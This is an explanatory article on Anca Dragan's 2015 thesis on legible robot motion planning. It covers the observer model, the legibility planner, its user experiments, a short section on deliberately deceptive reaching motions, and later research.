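# Anca Dragan's Thesis "Legible Robot Motion Planning" (2015)

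## The thesis and the problem it set out to solve

Anca Dragan's *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, is about how a robot should move when a person is watching it. Motion planning is the part of robotics that deals with computing how a machine gets from one position to another. The thesis's methods and experiments mostly concern robot arms reaching for objects near people.

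Dragan's opening example is two people clearing a dining table together. When one starts reaching for the empty water bottle, the other guesses where the arm is going and reaches for the plate beside the bottle. They don't have to speak, because each can tell what the other is reaching for before the movement ends.

A robot with a conventional planner works poorly with people. Its motion is what Dragan calls functional, meaning that it reaches its goal without hitting anything. That is enough for an industrial arm packing parts or a robot vacuuming an empty room. But many planners for arms with many joints search by random sampling, so the robot can take a different path each time it makes the same reach. A person working beside it has trouble learning to predict its motion, and may have to wait until the gripper is almost touching an object to know what the robot is reaching for.

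### Putting the observer into the plan

The thesis is dated June 2015 and has the report number CMU-RI-TR-15-15. Siddhartha Srinivasa advised Dragan and chaired her committee, which met on 30 June, according to the defense notice. The other members were Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon's Human-Computer Interaction Institute, Geoff Gordon of its Machine Learning Department, and Henrik Christensen of Georgia Tech.

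Roboticists had already made robot motion around people more acceptable by planning around the person's body. Some planners predicted where a person would walk and kept clear. Others kept the robot in view, or handed over an object so that the person could take it without an awkward stretch. Dragan's central idea is to plan around the person's thinking as well, by making their inferences part of what the planner optimizes.

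Dragan distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal work it out quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, explain the difference through handwriting. People make some effort to write legibly for a reader, but in a diary they use their habitual scrawl, which is what a friend who opened it would expect.

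Earlier robotics papers had used the words "predictable" and "legible", often assuming that expected motion would make intentions clear. Dragan and Srinivasa describe some groups pursuing legibility by making motion more predictable, others by making the robot easier to see, and others by borrowing techniques from animation, such as a preparatory movement before the main one. Expected motion does make intentions clear when the robot has only one possible target. But when two bottles are close together, a straight reach toward one is also, for most of its length, a reasonable reach toward the other. The motion is predictable to an observer who knows the goal, but an observer who doesn't know it learns almost nothing about which bottle the robot is reaching for until the end.

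In the thesis, a trajectory, written ξ, is the robot's full path over time from a start to a goal. For an arm, this means the setting of every joint at every moment, not just the line the hand traces. The candidate goals, each written G, are the things the robot might be after, such as the bottle and the plate. The observer knows the candidates and has to pick which one is the robot's goal.

The cost function C scores each trajectory by how inefficient the observer would find it. This score reflects the observer's expectations and may have little to do with the energy the motors use. In the thesis's running example, C adds up squared speed over the whole movement, so the trajectory with the lowest score is a straight line at constant velocity.

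Bayes' rule connects these pieces. It is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and here it reads

P(G | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | G) · P(G).

The left side is the probability that the goal is G, given the motion so far. It is proportional to how likely that motion would be if G were the goal, times how likely G seemed beforehand. By default, Dragan treats all candidate goals as equally likely at the start. The remaining term, P(ξ | G), comes from the cost function C. The higher a trajectory's cost on the way to a goal, the less probable it is for a robot with that goal.

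### How people read goals from actions

The two properties come directly from psychology. In *'Obsessed with goals'*, Csibra and Gergely (2007) distinguish two inferences that people make about one another. In an "action-to-goal" inference, people infer someone's goal from what she is doing. For example, if a friend is putting coffee into the machine, they infer that there will soon be coffee. In a "goal-to-action" inference, people use someone's goal to predict what she will do. If they know the friend wants coffee, they expect her to fetch water and heat it. Legible motion supports action-to-goal inference, and predictable motion supports goal-to-action inference.

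Neither inference has a unique answer. Someone pouring water from a bottle into a cup might want to fill the cup, empty the bottle or cool the cup down, and someone who wants coffee could in principle begin by planting a coffee bush. Observers therefore need a further assumption to narrow the possibilities. Csibra and Gergely compare three proposals for how observers do this. People might recall what an action usually leads to, which is fast but fails when the action is new. They might imagine themselves in the actor's place, which works as long as the actor has a body and habits like their own. Or they might assume that the actor is efficient, and ask which goal the action would be a sensible way to reach.

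Dragan builds on the third, the natural choice for a robot because the observer need not have seen the motion before or be able to perform it. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) call the underlying assumption the principle of rational action. It holds that a goal explains an action only if the action looks like the most justifiable way of reaching that goal under the circumstances.

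The evidence comes largely from infants, whose expectations psychologists measure by how long they look at an event. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) began this line of experiments in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, and Csibra (2003) describes the procedure in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*. Infants repeatedly watched an animation in which one ball jumped over an obstacle to reach another ball. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. In one test film the ball still jumped, though it no longer needed to, and in the other it went straight across. Infants of nine and twelve months looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen it many times. In a control version the obstacle was behind the ball from the start, so the jump never served a purpose, and the infants' looking times gave no sign that they had attributed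 a goal.

The result held up in a variant with a lower barrier in place of the tall one, reported by Chuey, Asaba and colleagues (2021) in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*. In a laboratory, 20 six-month-olds looked at the needlessly high jump for about 16 seconds on average and at the efficient one for about 11. Another 27 infants, tested at home over video calls, showed the same difference. Both samples are small, but their results agree with the original.

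Psychologists have disagreed about how much the infants understand. According to the 1995 paper, they interpret the ball as a rational agent with intentions. Csibra and Gergely later argued that an infant needs only to relate an action, an end state and the physical constraints, without attributing beliefs or desires to the ball. This simpler account is enough for the thesis, because its observer infers only the robot's goal. It matters more for Dragan that the expectation extends beyond human actors. Csibra and Gergely list studies in which infants applied it to hands, puppets, geometric shapes and robots.

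The principle doesn't specify how to measure efficiency. The shortest path is an obvious candidate for a ball on a screen, but much less so for a two-armed robot with unfamiliar joints, and people in Dragan's first experiment disagreed about what was efficient. Joint work may make efficiency even harder to define. Mascaro and Csibra (2022), in *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*, showed 32 fourteen-month-olds pairs of agents whose actions were individually efficient. The infants looked longer when the combination was wasteful. Dragan's C scores only the robot's own trajectory, so a person clearing a table with the robot could expect it to minimize their combined effort, which C doesn't measure.

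### From inferring a goal to conveying one

Earlier Bayesian models in plan recognition, language understanding and cognitive science had already turned the principle of rational action into probabilities, as Dragan acknowledges. The closest is Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), which proposes that an observer has a mental model of how a rational agent plans, and uses it to work backwards from the behavior to the goal that would have produced it.

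In their first experiment, 16 people watched short films of a dot, described as an alien, moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. Each film stopped partway, and the viewer rated how likely each goal was. The model also computed how likely each goal was, using Bayes' rule and the assumption that the alien usually but not always took the most efficient next step.

When the alien walked around a solid wall, people could not tell whether it was heading for the goal in the upper corner or the lower one, since the detour lay on the shortest route to both. When the wall had a gap and the alien still went around, both people and the model rated the lower goal less likely early on, because an alien heading there would have gone through the gap.

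The version that best matched people's ratings in this experiment allowed the alien to change its goal, which gives recent steps more weight than old ones. Dragan's observer is simpler and assumes one goal for the whole reach. But her setting is harder, because an arm moves continuously through a space with one dimension for each joint, whereas Baker and colleagues used a grid of 17 by 9 squares with nine possible actions. Much of the technical work in the thesis goes into approximations that keep the calculation feasible in that space.

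Conceptually, the thesis moves from inferring intent to conveying it. An observer infers a robot's goal by comparing possible goals for a given trajectory. To convey its goal, the robot instead compares trajectories and looks for the one that will lead the observer to assign that goal the highest probability. The two problems have different solutions, even though they sound similar.

Suppose a robot is reaching for the left of two bottles, and an observer initially thinks either bottle is equally likely to be the goal. A straight reach has probability 0.5 if the goal is the left bottle and 0.4 if it is the right one, so an observer who sees it gives the left bottle a probability of 0.5/0.9, or about 56 percent. A reach that swings out to the left has probability 0.1 if the goal is the left bottle and 0.01 if it is the right one. When the goal is the left bottle, this reach is one-fifth as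 likely as the straight one, but it leaves the observer about 91 percent sure of the goal. These numbers are invented, but the same pattern holds whenever the most likely motion fits both goals. This is why Dragan argues that a planner cannot aim only for predictability and expect the motion to make the goal clear as well.

### How the thesis grew out of papers

The thesis draws together ten conference papers from 2011 to 2015, but its chapters don't follow the order in which the papers appeared. The earliest two don't involve an observer. In 2011 Dragan, Nathan Ratliff and Srinivasa worked on trajectory optimization, which starts from a rough path and improves it step by step. A hand can grasp a bottle in many ways, so they let the optimizer choose from a set of final arm positions, where classic planners aimed at just one. A second paper that year, with Gordon, used a robot's past trajectories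 to predict a good starting path for a new task.

Assistive teleoperation came next, in 2012. This is remote control in which the robot guesses what the operator is reaching for and helps. The thesis covers it near the end, among the extensions of legibility, but Dragan and Srinivasa were modeling how a robot could infer a person's goal before they published on how a person infers a robot's. Their 2014 article refers back to the teleoperation paper where the legibility model requires a difficult sum over all possible trajectories.

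Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) first presented the thesis's central distinction in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, at the Human-Robot Interaction conference (HRI) in March 2013. A planner that generates legible motion followed in June at Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS), and the 2014 journal article merged the two. Three more papers in 2014 covered familiarization (showing people examples of a robot's motion so that they learn what to expect), motion that deliberately misleads an observer, and pointing gestures. Work in 2015 included a study, with Shira Bauman and Forlizzi, of people and a robot working in a shared space, and a method for adapting movements that a person has demonstrated.

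Much of the theory was therefore published two years before the thesis. The HRI paper defines legible and predictable motion in nearly the same words as the thesis and links them to the two inferences from psychology. It also includes the cost function and a predictability score that falls exponentially as cost rises. It reports the first experiment, which compared a more predictable reach with a more legible one, performed by a dot on a screen, a human actor and HERB, the laboratory's two-armed mobile robot. The researchers designed those reaches by hand. Their model could be used to score a trajectory, but a method for generating legible trajectories automatically came only with the RSS paper.

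Dragan extends this with definitions of functional motion and of consistent motion, which changes only a little when the task changes a little. She also derives the exponential score, which the HRI paper proposed without a derivation. She starts from an observer who expects trajectories to have a certain average cost, then applies the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the probability distribution that fits this expectation while assuming as little as possible beyond it. The resulting distribution has the exponential form.

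The HRI paper also identified two obstacles to generating predictable motion: learning what C is for a given person and finding a trajectory that minimizes it. The thesis addresses the first in its treatment of learning from demonstration and the second in its treatment of optimization, which relies largely on the tools from 2011. It then covers the legibility planner and its limit on how far the robot may stray from expected motion, the study of shared work, and the extensions to deception, pointing and teleoperation.

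## Predictability and legibility as opposite inferences

Dragan writes the two inferences as functions. I_P takes a goal and returns the trajectory an observer would expect, and I_L takes the trajectory seen so far and returns the goal the observer would guess. Motion is more predictable the closer it is to I_P(G), where G is the robot's goal, and more legible the sooner I_L returns G. Both definitions depend on the observer, so the same motion can be predictable to one person and surprising to another.

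Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, call behavior "explicable" when it matches what the observer expects, which Dragan calls predictability. They use "predictable" for behavior that, once begun, can be finished in only a few ways. If a robot can reach its goal by several equally short routes, all of them are explicable, but the observer can't predict the remaining steps until the robot makes a move that rules out the alternatives.

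### From expected cost to probability

The exponential score follows from the average cost K that the observer expects. If K is the lowest cost possible, the observer is certain that the robot will take the best trajectory, and a higher K leaves room for others. To find the maximum-entropy distribution, Dragan maximizes

−∫ P(ξ) log P(ξ) dξ

subject to an average cost of K and a total probability of 1. Attaching a multiplier λ to the first constraint and μ to the second, and setting the derivative with respect to P(ξ) to zero, gives −log P(ξ) − 1 − λC[ξ] − μ = 0. Therefore

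P(ξ) ∝ exp(−λC[ξ]).

This is the noisily rational model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, which Dragan's later research applies to people's own behavior. The lowest-cost trajectories are the most likely, but others remain possible, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by the same factor. The multiplier λ expresses how strictly the observer expects efficiency. Dragan absorbs it into C, so the predictability score is exp(−C[ξ]). Choosing C therefore means guessing both which trajectories the observer considers efficient and how surprising the observer would find an inefficient one.

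### From a partial path to a goal

Legibility requires the probability of each goal given an unfinished movement. Let S be the start and Q the robot's current position. If the goal is G, the probability of seeing the path from S to Q is the share of all trajectories from S to G that begin with that path, weighted by how probable they are:

P(S→Q | G) = exp(−C[S→Q]) · ∫exp(−C[Q→G]) / ∫exp(−C[S→G]).

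The numerator integrates over every trajectory from Q to the goal, and the denominator over every trajectory from the start to the goal. A computer can evaluate these integrals exactly for a robot with few degrees of freedom. An arm with many joints would require too much computation, so Dragan approximates the integrals with Laplace's method.

The method relies on the fact that the cheapest trajectories contribute most to each integral. At the cheapest one the slope of the cost is zero, so a second-order expansion describes nearby costs by their curvature alone. This turns the integral into a Gaussian one with a known value: exp(−cost of the cheapest trajectory), times a factor for the curvature. If C is quadratic, the curvature is constant and the factor cancels when the goals' probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. With Bayes' rule, what remains is

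P(G | S→Q) ∝ exp(−C[S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) · P(G),

where V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G. Instead of summing over infinitely many trajectories, the robot needs only the cost of the best one from each point. A goal becomes improbable when the path so far would be a wasteful way of reaching it.

If C is the same for every goal, the term C[S→Q] also cancels. The observer's belief then depends on where the robot is now, not on how it got there. This simplifies planning, although a real observer might well take an earlier swerve into account.

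The legibility score is a weighted average, over the whole movement, of the probability that the observer gives to the robot's actual goal G_R:

Legibility[ξ] = ∫ P(G_R | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

The weight f(t) is larger early on, because a goal that becomes clear only at the end is of little use to a collaborator. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the movement's duration.

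### Why the expected path reveals less

Suppose a hand starts at (0, 0) and its goal is at (3, 4), and the other possible goal is at (−3, 4). Let C be path length, and let the goals be equally likely at first. Path length keeps the arithmetic simple, but it isn't quadratic, so the formula is a rougher approximation here. Both goals are 5 units from the start.

If the hand moves one unit straight toward its goal, it gets 1 unit closer to that goal and about 0.18 units closer to the other one. The true goal's probability is then e^1 / (e^1 + e^0.18), or 0.69. If the hand instead moves one unit sideways, to (1, 0), it gets only 0.53 units closer to its goal but 0.66 units further from the other, and the probability is 0.77. The sideways move makes less progress, but it makes the true goal easier to infer because it takes the hand away from the other object.

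The detour lengthens the whole path from 5 to 5.47, which makes it about 0.62 times as probable as the straight path to an observer who knows the goal. Its legibility score, at constant speed and with the weight T − t, is 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the straight path. The straight path is the most predictable one, so any change made to help an observer who doesn't know the goal lowers the predictability score.

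The conflict grows as the goals move closer together. With goals at (1, 4) and (−1, 4), moving one unit straight toward the true goal gives it a probability of only 0.54, because nearly all of that movement also leads toward the other goal. Moving one unit sideways gives 0.62 and lengthens the path from 4.12 to 5. To reach the 0.69 that the straight move gave before, the hand has to go about 1.8 units sideways. The path is then 44 percent longer than the straight one and about one-sixth as probable to someone who knows the goal. Dragan finds the same pattern in trajectories from her legibility planner, which depart further from the expected path when the candidate goals are closer together. She uses the trust region to limit how far they can depart.

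These numbers also depend on λ. If the observer expected efficiency twice as strictly, the straight move in the original layout would give 0.84 instead of 0.69.

### The experiment with 432 people

To test whether real observers show the same conflict, Dragan and her coauthors recruited 432 people in the United States online, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each participant watched the dot (the "point robot"), HERB or the human actor reach for one of two objects that stood close together. The more legible of the hand-designed reaches swung out to the right.

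The researchers tried to vary only the path. HERB's timing, elbow position and finger movements were the same in both videos, and they cropped out the human actor's head so that gaze couldn't reveal the goal. The model's scores for HERB's two trajectories were fairly close, at 0.54 and 0.42 for predictability and 0.63 and 0.67 for legibility.

Separate groups judged predictability and legibility. People in the predictability groups knew the goal. They imagined and drew the path they expected, then watched both videos of one character and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched that path. People in the legibility groups each watched one video and stopped it when they recognized the goal.

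As Dragan predicted, viewers' guesses scored higher for the legible trajectories than for the predictable ones, averaging 6.75 against 5.73 (p = .019). A wrong guess scored zero, and a correct guess scored more the earlier it came. Random guessing at random times would average 2.5. The advantage was weaker for the human actor. People watching the actor's legible reach were usually right, but they waited longer before answering. Dragan suggests that viewers have firm expectations about human movement and lose confidence when someone moves even slightly oddly.

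Participants also rated the predictable trajectories as closer to their expectations overall, by 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. Dragan and Srinivasa report that both effects were small, and that the choice of trajectory explained about 2 percent of the variation in each. A difference that small could still matter to someone who works beside a robot all day, but it doesn't mean that most individual guesses would change.

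The overall predictability result combines very different results for different characters. The effect was clear for the point robot (p < .001). For the human actor, the thesis and the 2014 journal article both print an adjusted p-value of 0.28, which is far from significant, yet describe the hypothesis as holding. The value may be a misprint for 0.028, but as published, the evidence supports the prediction only for the point robot.

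The prediction failed for HERB. People found the legible trajectory at least as predictable as the straight one, and their drawings split between straight lines and curves resembling the legible path.

To understand why, Dragan asked five people without a technical background how they expected HERB to reach for the object. One thought its large hand would come in from the right to avoid knocking over the other object, and another expected the same approach because the robot would be more careful than a human. A third expected it to move one joint at a time, in two straight segments. A fourth imagined a grasp from above, and the fifth thought HERB would push against the other object for support. Three of them expected a path from the right or bending to the right for reasons unrelated to communication, so the legible trajectory would look natural to them.

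A second follow-up first showed 16 people online HERB making a predictable reach to a different location. About 70 percent then chose the straight trajectory as the better match to their expectations. The thesis reports this as significantly better than chance (p = .0251), but 11 choices out of 16 would give a p-value of about 0.1. The test may have counted two choices per person, since 22 out of 32 would give exactly .0251. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that one example is enough to correct people's expectations.

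### Guessing what people expect

The main objection to this approach is that it computes both scores from C, which is a guess. The HERB result shows that the guess can be wrong, and the interviews suggest that no single C would suit everyone. Legibility seems less sensitive to errors in C, since HERB's legible trajectory did help people identify the goal. This makes some sense, because when two objects are side by side, moving away from one is likely to suggest that it isn't the goal under many ideas of efficiency. The same might not hold with more objects or a more complex layout.

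One of Dragan's two responses is to have people show the robot how they expect it to move. In principle, a robot could work out C from such demonstrations, but this is intractable for an arm with many joints. Dragan instead adapts a demonstrated trajectory to a new start and goal by finding the closest trajectory that fits them, and learns from further examples what "closest" should mean. On held-out pointing gestures by HERB, the learned measure reproduced an expert's demonstrations better than the standard one did. Adapting demonstrations can make motion more predictable, but it doesn't recover the C needed to compute the legibility score.

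The other response is familiarization, in which the person learns from the robot. Dragan showed 25 people 13 videos of HERB reaching for a bottle at different places on a table, and told them to learn how it moves. Before and after, for each of six test situations, they picked which of three videos showed the motion they expected, or said that none did. Correct choices rose from 62 to 77 percent. Accuracy reached only 84 percent even for situations that had been among the examples, and it didn't improve for bottle positions at the limits of the task.

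Dragan then made the motion less natural by changing the cost C so that HERB moved its shoulder more and its wrist less, the opposite of what people do. Recognition started at 34 percent, about chance, and rose to 48 percent. When the more natural motion was among the options, slightly more people chose it than the one they had been trained on. Adding examples didn't help, and people who saw 29 did worse than those who saw 13 or 21. People can learn how a robot moves to some extent, but a designer can't choose an arbitrary C and expect them to adapt.

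Better prediction also led some people to stand too close to the robot. Dragan asked 16 people to stand beside HERB, as close as they could while still feeling confident that the arm wouldn't hit them. After familiarization they stood about 7 inches closer on average. Five of the eight who had seen the natural motion were now too close to be safe, as were three of the eight who had seen the unnatural one. The average position was almost exactly the safe distance, so people had judged it well but left themselves no margin for error. Dragan concludes that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it keeps people cautious. This conclusion is tentative and worth testing further, since the study was small and the effect was only marginally significant (p = .059).

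### Learning the observer from data

A more direct solution is to replace the guessed C with a model fitted to people's judgments, as *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) proposes. A neural network scores how strongly passing through a given point suggests a given goal. The method adds up each candidate goal's scores along a trajectory and converts the totals into probabilities that an observer would name each goal. Researchers can train the network to match how often people choose each goal when shown a set of trajectories. Dragan derives goal guesses from an assumption about what people consider efficient, whereas this method can fit the guesses without that assumption.

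In the published test, Wallkötter and colleagues generated 100,000 random trajectories for a simulated arm and labeled them with existing hand-written scores, including Dragan's, instead of human guesses. The network reproduced Dragan's score with about 90 percent accuracy in layouts it hadn't seen. This shows that the method can represent her model of the observer, but not that it has found a better one. The network needed about 10,000 examples to reach 80 percent accuracy, which the researchers consider too many for people to label by hand. Dragan's five interviewees all expected something different, but a separate model for each person would need far more data than anyone is likely to provide.

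Other researchers do not model the observer explicitly. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022) distinguishes methods that score trajectories with a mathematical model of human expectations from "model-free" methods, some of which copy recorded human movements. Copying people removes the need to write down C, but it assumes that observers expect a robot to move like a person, and at least some of Dragan's interviewees did not.

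More recent work has moved toward learning, though often for only part of the problem. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a shift from Dragan's cost-based optimization to learned observer models and to robots that learn legible motion by reinforcement learning. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses diffusion models, which generate a motion by gradually removing noise from a random one, to produce motion with an adjustable degree of legibility. It treats the observer's belief given the whole path up to that point as impractical to obtain, and uses a belief based on the robot's position instead. The earlier path also makes no difference under Dragan's formula with a shared C, so this substitution loses less than it might seem.

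Learning to generate legible motion is different from learning what observers think, and researchers still use hand-written observer models. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), which plans for several observers at once, reuses an earlier model in which people infer the goal that the motion would reach most efficiently. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) measures legibility with Dragan's formula and sets C to the trajectory's total length. Nearly the same assumption failed to predict what people expected of HERB.

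## Planning legible motion and testing it with people

The first experiment used hand-drawn reaches. The planner that replaced them comes from Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), and the thesis adopts it almost unchanged.

### From the expected path to an exaggerated one

The planner starts with the most predictable path and improves it in small steps. It stores the path as a list of waypoints. At each waypoint it works out which small shift would raise the observer's probability for the true goal the fastest. The shift is proportional to

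f(t) · P(G_R) · Σ_G P(G) · (V′_G − V′_{G_R}).

Here each P is the observer's belief at that moment, and V′_G is the direction in which the cost of getting to G rises fastest. −V′_{G_R} pulls the waypoint toward the true goal. Each V′_G pushes the waypoint away from another candidate goal, and pushes harder if the observer still finds that goal likely.

In the earlier example, the hand starts at (0, 0), its goal is at (3, 4) and the other object is at (−3, 4). If C is squared speed, the pull and the push combine into a shift directly to the right at every waypoint. The size of the shift depends on P(1 − P), where P is the probability the observer assigns to the true goal. This product is 0.25 when the observer is undecided and about 0.01 when the observer is 99 percent sure, so the shift is largest where the goal is still unclear.

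Moving every waypoint independently could make the path jagged, so the planner multiplies the shifts by a matrix, A⁻¹, which spreads each one along the path. Each shift has its full effect at its own waypoint and tapers to nothing at the start and the goal. The planner then recalculates the observer's beliefs for the new path and repeats the process. With the squared-speed C, the planner can run in real time on HERB's seven-joint arm.

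With two bottles, the planned reach swings out on the side away from the wrong bottle. Animators call this exaggeration, and it is one of Disney's twelve principles of animation. Dragan emphasizes that nobody programmed it as a strategy. The same calculation applied to HERB's fingers makes the hand open wider than necessary for the larger of two objects, and less widely than usual for the smaller one. Exaggeration doesn't help when the target is the middle of three objects in a row. The most legible reach is then straight, because a swing to either side would suggest one of the neighboring objects.

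The underlying optimizer, CHOMP, has a separate term that pushes the arm away from obstacles, but it improves one path step by step and can get stuck. In 170 simulated problems of reaching for a bottle, CHOMP found a collision-free path within 20 seconds about 75 percent of the time. A random-sampling planner did so 90 percent of the time, though its paths were about 30 percent longer on average. Legibility can also conflict with avoiding obstacles. When the swing away from the wrong object leads toward an obstacle, the planner moves the arm closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect.

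### When the score rewards absurd paths

The legibility score doesn't limit how much the planner exaggerates. Suppose the hand in the example first moves sideways to (10, 0), and C is again path length. The hand is then about 8.1 units from its goal and 13.6 from the other object, which gives the true goal a probability of 0.996, but the full path grows from 5 units to 18. Going out to (100, 0) would raise the probability to 0.998 and lengthen the path to 197 units.

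An observer who knew the goal would find the 18-unit path about 470,000 times less probable than the straight one. This doesn't lower the legibility score, because the score only compares the goals on its list, and the detour is an even worse way to reach the other object. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that with two goals and the squared-speed C, the push on each waypoint never reaches zero, however long the path gets, so the motion can become arbitrarily unpredictable.

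Real observers can consider more explanations than the model includes. Someone who sees an arm swing far away from both bottles may decide that it is broken, or that it is reaching for neither. Dragan calls this the "something else" hypothesis. To address it, she adds a trust region, which requires C[ξ] ≤ β. When a step would take the path over this limit, the planner removes the part of the step that raises C and corrects any remaining excess. Dragan acknowledges that this is an approximation. The trust region keeps the planner away from paths where the observer model fails, but it doesn't fix the model, and someone still has to choose β.

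To find a good value for β, Dragan and Srinivasa made seven videos of a dot heading for one of two goals. One showed the predictable path, and the other six showed legible paths with β set to 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Each participant watched one video and guessed the goal, and the researchers scored the guesses for speed and accuracy as in the first experiment. Among the 297 usable responses, every path with β of 20 or more scored significantly better than the predictable one, and β = 40 had the best average score.

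The researchers had expected scores to fall again at high values of β, but they found no significant drop. The scoring method may have missed one, since people tended either to guess almost immediately or to wait until the end, and their answers therefore revealed little about the middle of the movement.

In a follow-up, 90 people therefore saw the first half of a path, guessed the goal, and rated both their confidence and how strongly they believed the dot was heading for neither goal. Confidence was higher at β = 40 than at either 0 or 320, and belief in "neither" was much stronger at 320 than at 40 (p < .001). For the difference in confidence between 40 and 320, both the paper and the thesis give p = 0.45, which would not be significant. The reported test statistic implies a value of about 0.02, so 0.45 is probably a misprint.

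The follow-up is good evidence that too much exaggeration confuses people. But β = 40 is only the best of the values tried for one dot in one scene, and a designer would have to find β again for a different robot or layout.

### Making tea with HERB

Dragan and her coauthors also tested the planner in a mock coffee shop, where 18 people filled tea orders with HERB, because working with a robot is different from watching a video of one. The robot fetched a colored cup and the participant gathered ingredients from bins of the matching color, so participants had to work out which cup HERB was reaching for before they could start. After a practice round with predictable motion, everyone did the task three times, once each with functional, predictable and legible motion. The order of the three varied, and all the robot's movements took the same time.

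Each round had four orders. Participants knew that HERB would take the two front cups before the two back cups, so they had to guess only on the first and third orders. The third order was the main test of legibility because the back cups were close together, while the front cups were far apart.

On that order, people identified the cup 33 percent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. They took much longer with functional motion than with either. The total time people took to finish their part didn't differ significantly between legible and predictable motion (p = .27), although 15 participants finished sooner with legible motion. Video recordings showed some participants looking back at the robot to check their guess, which used up part of the time they had saved. Twelve people preferred legible motion overall. On the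 first order, where the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion.

Functional motion probably did worse in this study than it would in everyday use, because Dragan generated a small set of functional paths for each reach and chose the least legible. This doesn't affect the 33 percent figure, which compares the other two kinds of motion. But she also designed the task to make motion matter. HERB didn't respond to the participant, and the choice of ingredients depended entirely on the cup. Someone who could ask the robot, or who had other work to do in the meantime, would probably gain less from legible motion. Dragan also expects the need for legibility to decrease somewhat as people get used to a robot, and participants had little time to get used to HERB in four orders per round.

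Participants rated the legible motion at least as predictable as the predictable one, which surprised Dragan. Some called the legible motion "direct" or "efficient", and some mistakenly thought the predictable reach had started toward the wrong cup. Her explanation is that when a motion helps people do the task, they rationalize and come to believe it is what they would have expected.

Alternatively, C may have been wrong for HERB from the start, as the first experiment suggested. Dragan replies that the tea-makers had already seen predictable motion in their practice round, which should have corrected their expectations. But her evidence for that correction comes from the 16-person follow-up, so the tea study can't show which explanation is right.

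### Misleading an observer

A planner can also hide the robot's goal by minimizing legibility. With two candidate goals, this makes the robot move as if it were reaching for the wrong one. Dragan compared this decoy strategy with a path that alternates between the goals and one that keeps both about equally likely. In an online study with 313 people, the decoy strategy misled people the most, as the model predicted. When HERB made a decoy reach, people who were fooled explained that its first movement would have been an inefficient way to reach the other bottle, which matches the model's assumption about how observers infer goals.

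Dragan then had 12 people play a game in which they tried to grab a bottle before HERB could take it. HERB moved predictably in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Afterwards, the players rated HERB a better adversary but trusted it less (p < .01). Only seven thought the deception was intentional. Others attributed it to the way the arm had to move, or to a programmer. One player said their trust didn't fall because the robot had broken no rules.

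The sample is tiny, but later research found a similar trade-off. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), people enjoyed playfully deceptive handovers more than straight ones, but rated the robot as less reliable, less transparent and less safe.

### How the method has fared since

The original planner assumes the observer sees everything, including depth. But someone sitting beside the robot may barely notice a sideways swing that is obvious from across the table. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa addressed this in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (2016) by projecting the path and the goals onto the flat image the observer sees, and measuring C there. From the side, the farther bottle appears higher in the image, so the robot exaggerates upward instead of sideways. If something hides part of the path, the planner stops exaggerating that part and exaggerates the visible part more.

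Both changes improved people's guesses about a moving dot. For a simulated arm, correct guesses rose from 20 to 44 percent, so most guesses were still wrong. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that arm motion may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest using the robot's head and torso as well.

Researchers usually test a legibility method by comparing its best path with a path from one other method. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkötter and his coauthors instead designed a fixed set of paths by hand and asked people to guess the goals. They checked how well ten scoring methods, including Dragan's, predicted how often people guessed correctly. The first test had 640 participants, who each watched a real arm make one of eight reaches, stopped at four different points. Most correlations were around 0.5 in size, and Dragan's score did about as well as the others. Some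 of the correlation may simply reflect how far the arm had moved, since people generally guess better after seeing more of the movement.

Dragan's score did worse in the second test, in which 102 people watched a simulated arm from one of three angles. Of the two paths tested, the score rated a straight reach as more legible, but people guessed better with the other. Because there were only two paths, this is one wrong ranking and doesn't show that the score usually fails. Overall, the researchers recommend a score by Bodden and colleagues that measures how directly the hand is moving toward its target. They didn't tune any of the methods to their scenes, which may have put some at a disadvantage.

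Clutter is a more serious problem for the whole approach. In *Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024), 40 people watched Baxter robots reach for one of five well-spaced objects or one of 20 crowded together. The study compared Bodden's planner with a new one that steers the hand away from the other objects. The two did about equally well with five objects. With 20, the new planner did better, but people's guesses were much less accurate with both planners than they had been with five. Some decline is inevitable with four times as many objects. The study didn't test Dragan's planner, but hers would face the same difficulty, because when other objects surround the target, there is no clear direction in which to exaggerate the motion.

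Other recent extensions have not yet been tested with people. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, each observer sees only part of the scene, and the robot has to inform some observers and mislead others. In one simulation with a single friendly observer, its path scored 0.452 for legibility, barely above the straight line's 0.440. Running the optimizer for longer also produced increasingly extreme paths, the problem Dragan introduced β to prevent. The diffusion planner in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* matched the best existing methods at maximum legibility, but only in simulated reaching tasks.

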